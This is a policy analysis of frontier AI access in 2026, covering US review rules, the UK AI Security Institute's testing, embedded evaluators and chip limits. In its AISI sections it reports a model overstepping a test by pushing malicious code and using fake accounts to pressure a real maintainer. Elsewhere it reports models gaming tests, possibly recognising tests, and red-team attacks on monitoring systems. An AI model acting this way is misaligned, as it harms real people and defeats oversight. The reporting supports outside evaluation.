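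The large labs also helped shape the rules. Three of them commented on the draft, and by September officials were still generally leaving smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions, as Gold reported. Officials had good reason to ask the makers of frontier models how a review of those models would work. But companies tend to recommend requirements they already meet, and nobody outside the process could spot such a requirement and object to it.

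Customers are a third source of entrenchment. Section 2 of the order tells officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If the leaked definition is right, only closed models can be covered, so the developer of an open model would escape the review but miss any business that comes with covered status. The trusted partners will also spend their early weeks writing software around the models they have, which will make it harder to switch to another developer. The effect on competition between the partners and their own rivals could be larger, because a bank that gets a model two months before another has a two-month head start in building on it.

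A partner list could give ten banks an advantage over a thousand others without changing the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, for AI models. Besanson's κ, the share of paying customers shut out, would measure the exclusion, but only if enough of the list were public to calculate that share.

The letter contains no data to support its claim, and little could have been available in September, when the framework was a month old. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes the same case by comparing the situation to a race in which only some competitors know the rules. The comparison fits a developer close to the threshold but is misleading for one far below it.

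The most direct test of the claim is how long developers wait between finishing a model and releasing it generally. The claim is right if newcomers regularly wait longer than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do for models of similar ability. If only those three labs wait, while smaller companies launch at once and gain customers, it is wrong, at least so far. Interviews with investors could also show whether uncertainty about the rules has stopped anyone from funding a challenger.

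Drafts of the framework would show whether the three labs' comments changed it in ways that raise their competitors' costs. Protect Democracy's lawsuit might eventually lead to the release of some of these documents, although the government can withhold classified material and trade secrets. Changes in market share would be the weakest evidence, because prices and model quality affect market share much more than a 30-day review is likely to.

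The quickest check, for anyone with the partner list, would be to count how many partners were already large customers of, or investors in, the labs whose models they received early. If officials consider the names too sensitive to publish, an inspector general or a congressional committee could do the count in private and release only the percentages.

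## Allied governments and the British testing dispute

In June 2026 a US administration official ruled out exempting G7 allies from the export order on Anthropic's models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the British government's testers until American agencies had examined them, but it reportedly dropped the request in October. Allied governments rely on software that American models can attack, and Britain helps to test the models, but American companies and officials decide when any allied government gets access.

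### What the British institute does with a model

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and it is now part of the government's science and technology department. Bloomberg has described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Leading developers voluntarily let AISI test their models before release.

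AISI often tests a model with its safeguards switched off to learn what it could do for someone who had bypassed them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one such test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had undergone a security review. The network has no deliberate vulnerabilities, so a model has to find one its builders did not intend. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's newest model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

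The institute also looks for harmful behaviour that nobody requested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's tests of whether a model reliably acts as intended (alignment) and how easily an observer can spot misbehaviour. In another set of tests, GPT-6 Astra invented identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. This is a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, notes that the model touched no real systems.

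Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried the same thing on a real developer. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed but calls the incident serious.

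A developer can study its own model closely, but it can't easily get a rival's model with the safeguards off. AISI can test several companies' models in the same way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results, so Anthropic's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

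American officials could make the same comparison. The US government has had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and had updated both by May (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But after the June executive order, officials told the Commerce Department's testers to pause their public reports, so outsiders might never have seen the result.

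A second tester can also dispute a developer's explanation of its own results. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at recognising tests, in which case good scores would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Any developer would prefer the first explanation, so it helps to have someone else examine the evidence.

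AISI identified the July incident weeks after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to its partners, so testing before release had not prevented it. The incident therefore supports giving outside testers deep access more than it supports giving them early access.

### The September request and the October reversal

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access to it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic let similar American organisations test the model. AISI could still use the public version, Fable 5.1, but that version's safeguards would have hidden much of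 what the underlying model could do.

The timing made some people suspect that Anthropic was punishing AISI for publicising the July incident. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to those findings. Retaliation seems unlikely, because Anthropic itself went on to investigate the incident and published its analysis on the same day as AISI's.

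A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold back new models until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. A senior US official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

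If the policy was that old, it could explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. It is harder to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1. But the request concerned the order of testing and did not forbid sharing. The Americans may have finished testing Astra early enough for the British to test it before launch, and finished Mythos 5.1 too late. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. Both companies declined to comment, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether it held back Sol and Luna.

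| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, to partners | Tested, with the incident identified in July |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | White House asked for US tests first |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Results published on 1 December |

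On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again share models with AISI before release. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and lists Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered. Trump's representatives, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The evidence for the policy, like that for the request, therefore comes from press reports.

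Sharing appears to have resumed. AISI published its GPT-6.2 results two weeks after the model's release, which suggests it had the model before launch or very soon afterwards. If AISI received Mythos 5.1 after the reversal, that version would have been current for only about a month, because Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Britain is again allowed to test models early, but it has no guaranteed right to do so. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, describes AISI's access as a system of patronage that depends on American companies and now, officials suspect, on the US government. This seems right, since it took only a private request to interrupt the access and private lobbying to restore it. The June executive order also still gives the US government up to 30 days with a covered model before any other trusted partner, so Britain may get early access only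 after the US does.

### The G7 refusal and Europe's access to Mythos

British Prime Minister Keir Starmer had already sought an exemption at the G7 summit in Evian in June, days after the Commerce Department's order. It would have restored access to Fable and Mythos for British citizens and companies. The only evidence that the US refused is a comment from an unnamed Trump administration official, who told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

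Whether the official's logic holds depends on the purpose of the order. If officials feared that anyone could get around Fable's safeguards, a user in London was as dangerous as one in Boston, and an exemption made no sense. But the reason Lutnick gave in his letter was the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Export rules often treat allies more leniently when that is the concern. For example, the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule gave easier terms to 18 allies and partners, including every other member of the G7.

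European leaders also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI companies at the summit. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order there and that the meeting was inconclusive. Starmer may have raised the order separately. The refusal mattered for only two weeks, because Lutnick withdrew the controls for everyone on 30 June.

European organisations had trouble getting access to Mythos before and after the order. None was among the partners Anthropic named in April. Any that joined in the June expansion, reportedly including the EU's cybersecurity agency, could have used Mythos 5 for at most three days before the shutdown. Regaining access then depended on talks between Anthropic and US officials, and in September Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to Americans.

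The clearest case of a European public body using Mythos is AISI, which had access to Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off in July. Since October, Anthropic has taken applications for Mythos under published conditions. These should give a European power company a more reliable basis for planning than an invitation, although Anthropic can still refuse its application.

### Why Leicht and RUSI expect more exclusion

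In May, before any of these refusals, Leicht argued that security, scarce computing power and American politics would together shut other countries out. A developer worried about misuse gives access first to defenders it knows, most of whom are American. It also has good reason to vet foreign customers more strictly, because if rivals can copy its model through distillation within six months, it has only that long to recover the cost of research. It may refuse to keep weights in foreign data centres from which it thinks they could easily be stolen.

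A shortage of computing power weakens an ally's position as a customer, because a developer short of chips gains less from adding a country than an ordinary software company would and still has to pay to comply with that country's laws. Leicht also cites a proposal to give American buyers first refusal on American chips, and he thinks a similar rule could cover the models' output. He expects that once officials control access, they will use it as leverage in unrelated disputes, as the administration has used intelligence sharing to break trade deadlocks.

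Events since May support the security part of this argument well, but so far they support the computing part less. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to ordinary customers for less than a third of Mythos Preview's April price per token, and a European firm in a supported country can buy it on the same terms as an American one. There is little evidence yet on political leverage. Reports attribute October's reversal to lobbying and mention no concession in return, though governments rarely disclose such bargains.

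RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials, but objects to letting them decide who may use it. It uses the security studies term "securitisation", which means presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group can decide it outside ordinary politics. RUSI argues that "trusted partner" is a political designation used in place of a technical one, and asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or just what could be negotiated. Developers have no common standard for access, so each has to negotiate alone, and a developer that officials have recently punished is in a poor position to refuse them.

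The British dispute fits this account. The American official cited the companies' nationality as a reason and named no published test that a model had to pass before the British could have it. Anthropic, which had been under an export order that summer, kept Mythos from AISI in the same week that OpenAI let AISI test Astra. Pressure on one vulnerable company would explain the difference, but so would a slower American review of Anthropic's model.

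RUSI is less convincing when it treats new national AI projects as a sign of what exclusion will cause. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, one of RUSI's examples, in February, before Anthropic or the US government had restricted access to any models. Such projects show that governments already wanted more independence. The restrictions probably strengthened that wish, but it is too early to measure by how much.

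### The American reply

US officials can make a reasonable case for going first. The developers are American companies under American law, and if a test reveals something dangerous, the US government can act on it, whereas AISI can only advise. According to Politico's source, officials wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. Most governments would protect their own hospitals and power grids first if they could.

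Jurisdiction does not clearly determine which government should test a model first. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Britain has a claim to test some of Google's models first if priority depends on where a model is built, but no US ally has much of a claim to any frontier model if it depends on ownership.

Officials could also argue that every extra tester adds a place where a model or its findings might leak. AISI's July incident is the best evidence for this worry, since a government laboratory with a good reputation let a dangerous model reach the open internet. AISI has since improved its monitoring and the isolation of its tests, and it no longer leaves internet access on by default. A list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software would also be valuable to a spy, whichever tester held it.

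Still, AISI adds little to the total risk. More than 100 American organisations had permission to use Mythos 5 by the end of June, so adding one British institute would have lengthened the list by less than 1%. A tester can also work through the developer's servers without receiving the weights. The companies may be an easier target than AISI. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Irving is hardly neutral about AISI, but officials concerned about leaks should probably address security at the companies first.

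The American case supports a temporary head start, but not withholding a model from the British once US agencies have finished with it, particularly if the developer is already selling a version to the public.

### Data centres, national models and open models

Allies that want more dependable access can bargain for it, build their own models or use open ones.

Leicht prefers that countries bargain for access. A country would offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres on its territory in exchange for a contract that guarantees access to frontier models. If the discount were two cents per kilowatt-hour and the site drew one gigawatt all year, it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours and the discount would cost about $175 million a year. The investors would spend tens of billions of dollars on the building and its chips and would risk losing the use of them if they broke the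 contract, so the discount would give a medium-sized country a lot of leverage for the money.

A large site usually takes two years or more to plan, connect to the grid and build, so this plan does not help a government that wants access now. A contract with a company also does not bind the US government, so no promise to a foreign energy ministry would have stopped Anthropic from complying with the June order. Leicht expects the companies to lobby against such orders to protect their investments, which is plausible over months but not over a weekend. An ally that cut off the power in response would also hurt the site's other customers, including those in its own country. Data-centre deals therefore protect allies better against a developer's chip shortage than against an export order.

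Building a frontier model would give a country the most independence, but it costs the most and takes the longest. In Britain, a group that includes the defence contractors BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI. The European Commission has proposed a law to expand the computing infrastructure that such models need. A serious attempt would probably cost billions and take several years, while the American models kept improving. Newcomers may also find it harder to catch up by training on the leading models' answers, a method known as distillation, now that Anthropic blocks it. Leicht seems right to doubt that middle powers can solve the problem today by building their own models, and to want them to keep some ability to build in case everything else fails.

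Open models are the quickest and cheapest option. A government can download one in a day and run it on hardware worth a few hundred thousand dollars, and no foreign official can switch it off. The best open models are often Chinese, which creates a different dependence. Open models are also some months behind the frontier, which matters a great deal to a security agency whose opponents may have something newer, though hardly at all to a tax office summarising letters. RUSI finds that open models have closed much of the gap on cyber benchmarks but remain weaker at the hardest work of exploiting software flaws.

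A sensible ally would keep a tested open model ready now and negotiate data-centre deals for later. It would also tighten its data-centre security, which Leicht recommends because it removes one reason for American companies to stay away.

None of these options would help AISI do its job. Even if Britain owned the best open model in the world, it would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access to find out what Mythos 5.1 does with its safeguards off. The EU has such a power under its AI Act, but RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The power may also be of little use for a model that nobody offers in Europe. Britain has had better access in practice, but no legal right to it.

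### Testing first and testing alone

Whether one government should test first depends mostly on how much time that leaves for the second. A recent private assessment gives some idea of how long a useful test takes. OpenAI gave the biosecurity group SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. Four days later, SecureBio reported that an early version, with its separate biology filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch (SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026)). The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might never have noticed the weakness, but SecureBio found it while OpenAI could still fix it easily.

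That assessment took 18 days. If US agencies use their full 30 days and a second government then needs 18, the developer has to wait 48 days to launch, compared with 30 if the two test at the same time. A company with competitors close behind will be very reluctant to accept the extra 18 days. Unless someone reserves time for the second tester, it will get only the time left before the launch date, which may be none. A rule that the US tests first can therefore easily exclude the British from testing without anyone having decided to do so.

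Duplicate testing has drawbacks. Two governments may ask a company's engineers the same questions, or reach different conclusions and let the company choose the one it prefers. American testers may also know of threats to American systems that British testers don't. If the US government would not otherwise test a model, its insistence on going first strengthens oversight.

But the US government was already testing these models, so the September request could only reduce the number of testers. AISI did not examine Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had found the most alarming behaviour in the previous version. AISI is also more likely than the US government to publish its findings. If the American policy was the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, it weakened oversight of that model.

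A one-week head start would have given officials most of what they wanted with far fewer drawbacks. US agencies could use that week to look for urgent threats to American systems, and both governments could then test together for the rest of the 30 days.

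## Independent evaluators inside the companies

A government that loses early access to a model can lobby for it, but university researchers, journalists and rival firms usually have nothing to offer in return for access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, access close to that of its own employees. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November. These evaluators can see far more than other outsiders, but the companies chose them.

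### Why outsiders cannot repeat the tests

Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. If a developer keeps a model off the market, researchers have only the developer's own account of it. In April, maintainers could confirm that the flaws Anthropic had sent them were real, but they could not check how often Mythos Preview had failed or how much human help it had needed.

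The public version of a restricted model is a poor substitute for testing the full model. Fable passes flagged questions to an older model, so a laboratory that tests it on biology may be measuring the older model's knowledge. A careful researcher can discard those answers, but that leaves few results on the abilities that led to the restrictions. Since October, security researchers have been able to apply for access to Mythos itself, but the access tiers are for defensive work and authorised attacks, and the listed uses do not include checking Anthropic's claims.

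OpenAI's limited preview created the same difficulty for a shorter time. METR's *Updates* lists a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 26 June, the day the model went to about 20 approved companies. Other researchers could not run similar tests until thirteen days later.

Permission to query a model may not be enough to reproduce a test. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said in October that researchers may need the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She also mentioned the harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. A weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one, so a researcher without the developer's harness may get quite different results from the same model.

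There are few reliable figures on outside access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named five outside testers of its o3 model: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received both early versions and the final candidates. METR complained that it had little time with o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, but it found that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour.

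A few evaluators have since gained deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR use its most capable internal model and read its raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. The companies also decided which non-public information METR could disclose. All this evidence comes from developers and the evaluators they admitted, so it reveals little about researchers who asked for access and did not get it.

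Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good case for placing evaluators inside companies rather than only giving them better access from outside. It argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release comes too late. By then, the company may have used the model internally for months, and a badly behaved model could have sabotaged the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, which no test of the model can reveal. Apollo's main example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The cause arose much earlier in development, so Apollo thinks tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote the paper, but its argument holds regardless of who does the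 evaluating.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

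The two companies then set quite different terms. The table draws on what they and their evaluators have published.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff Transluce sends |
| Who pays | Donors fund METR, and Anthropic supplied free model use for its first assessment | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
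| What they may see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Models, records and staff within an agreed scope |
| What they may publish | Findings, with no veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
| How long it lasts | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

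Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators with expertise and no equity in the company. Its evaluators also include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

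Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. This makes METR's position look stronger than it is. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges made this argument a month before the October terms, and it still seems right because Anthropic took on the commitment voluntarily. Anthropic also decides itself whether a passage falls into a category it may redact.

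At OpenAI, each assessor has a separate task. OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several of the tasks. A team of six from Apollo will examine training data, test results and records of internal use to assess whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for bad behaviour that the company's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

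Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and it is hard to see as an audit. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that the company values its independence.

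Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

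Transluce is allowed to use at least one model that OpenAI runs only internally, but not to publish results about it. This is a serious restriction, because internal use is one of Apollo's main reasons for wanting evaluators inside the companies. The board committee will get the complete report, so directors can act on a bad result, but the public will not know whether there was one.

A different limit bars Apollo from publishing anything it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule is sensible because a casual remark may be wrong, but it also means that an employee's warning may go unpublished because OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how that weakens its conclusions.

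Critics think these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

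The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's answer is a fair defence of starting small, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. The pilots also have one advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, because several organisations will examine related questions about the same company. If Apollo and METR disagree about whether OpenAI's monitoring works, readers will learn something a single evaluator could not have told them.

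### What METR has found so far

Most of the published findings come from METR, which worked inside both companies either before the autumn announcements or outside the new agreements. In March, a METR employee reported on a three-week exercise in attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

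METR's longest assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it came before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. METR also studied Anthropic's records of test scores, headcount and computing, but did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

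METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. The main estimate, based on a combined index of test scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase.

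The interviews and internal data helped METR interpret such numbers. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this estimate little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail anyway.

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator was 1.97. The public statement was therefore true but conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had. Nobody outside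 the company could have discovered this by using its products.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this finding, which is good evidence that the company honors its promise not to veto publication.

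The public could not see much of the evidence, however, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

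McCandlish's defence is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing it could speed up everyone else, which many people worried about safety would regret. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive led it to remove a given paragraph. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the set categories in its October announcement. METR's next reports will be a better test of whether those categories are as narrow in practice as they are on paper.

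### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and go from drawing conclusions mainly about one system to examining the company as a whole.

| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best practice in AI as of January 2026, and the proposed minimum for frontier models |
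| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company; the near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Stronger assurance than AAL-2, but not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible |

The scale predates both arrangements, and its authors have not graded them, so these ratings are a matter of judgement. METR's work at Anthropic probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR examined how the company does research, questioned staff and read a private report, all of which fit AAL-2. But it largely relied on Anthropic's data without checking it, and Anthropic could decline its requests. The October arrangement could reach AAL-2 if METR's six staff use their access to check the company's figures at the source. They would also have to examine more of the company, because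 a full audit under this scale includes misuse and the security of the model weights.

OpenAI's pilots mostly belong at AAL-1. Transluce will review selected tests for six weeks, and METR will study a single training run in depth. Apollo comes closest to AAL-2, since it will track the same concern through training, testing and internal use. Goodfire's work falls outside the scale because its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models.

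Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce were among the paper's many authors. These organizations have an interest in a standard that calls for deeper access, and they know better than most people what evaluators lack. The levels also describe how confident the auditor is after seeing the evidence. Readers of a heavily redacted report have to trust the auditor as well, so a redacted AAL-2 audit may give the public little more assurance than a good AAL-1 audit published with its evidence.

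An audit's conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold and to withdraw them when those conditions change. METR's estimate applies to October 2026. If AI really is doubling the speed of Anthropic's research, then while evaluators spend eleven weeks preparing a report, the company will make about as much progress as it used to make in twenty-two weeks.

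### Have the companies rationed their critics?

Deep access for a few people and ordinary access for many tend to expose different faults. Suppose each of n outside researchers has an independent chance p of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 outside researchers each have a 2% chance of finding a flaw, the formula gives about an 87% chance that at least one will. A single embedded team would have to be very good to match that. But if the only evidence of the flaw is in the training records, outside researchers can't find it, however many there are. These figures are invented. Real researchers also often try the same things, which makes a crowd less effective than the formula suggests.

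The public discovers some faults quickly. The bug bounty on Fable 5 turned up no universal jailbreak, yet within four days of the launch US officials had a report of a way around the safeguards. The comparison is loose because the reported technique was apparently narrower than a universal jailbreak, but it is still a reason not to treat a few hours or weeks of expert testing as a replacement for wide use. However, only an insider could have found the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates.

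This division of labour doesn't resolve the complaint that a company should not choose its own critics. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to be a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify some of METR's people. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff raises a similar worry. OpenAI can reasonably screen for security and conflicts of interest, but it could also use this power to keep out a well-informed former employee whom it finds troublesome.

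METR depends less on money from the companies it evaluates than most auditors do. METR says that donations fund it, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments, so it could survive financially without Anthropic. Access is harder to replace, and an evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing inside the leading companies has a reason to avoid offending them, even if they never threaten it.

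The best reply is METR's record. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion". METR criticised a staff survey Anthropic had relied on, citing its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wanted a compliant evaluator. But this is one case, and the finding did not threaten a product launch. The arrangement will face a harder test when METR concludes that a finished model is too dangerous to release and a competitor is about to launch a similar one.

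Companies can also argue that they must limit the number of insiders to prevent leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk justifies limiting how many people see the most valuable secrets, but it isn't a reason for the company to choose them. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, so that developers cannot seek out a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an auditor. OpenAI's protocols include such waiting periods.

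Wider access for ordinary researchers would be easier to arrange. Anthropic already checks identities and monitors use for its cybersecurity programme, so it could add a tier for academics who want to repeat its published tests, at least those that don't involve writing cyberattacks or handling dangerous biology. They would not need to see training records or work in the company's offices. They could report whether they got the same results, and Anthropic would have much less say over who checked its work.

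Choosing the embedded evaluators is the harder problem, because the company has to let them in. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If it proposes that someone else select them and agrees not to dismiss them at will, it will have answered most of Gyges's objections. His objection that there are too few evaluators would remain, because six people cannot follow everything that happens in a company the size of Anthropic.

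## Chip limits on China and the spread of Chinese open models

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to examine a closed model, but anyone with the hardware can examine a model whose weights are public. In late 2026 the strongest models with public weights come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The US government limits the computing power these companies can buy or rent, and the leading American developers refuse to serve them. Meanwhile, large American companies have built products on the models these Chinese companies give away.

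### How a chip limit becomes a limit on models

The computation used to train a model is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the length of the run. A developer with half as many chips has to train for twice as long, train a smaller model or find a more efficient method. Developers also need chips to run the finished model for customers, so a shortage can limit a product that already exists.

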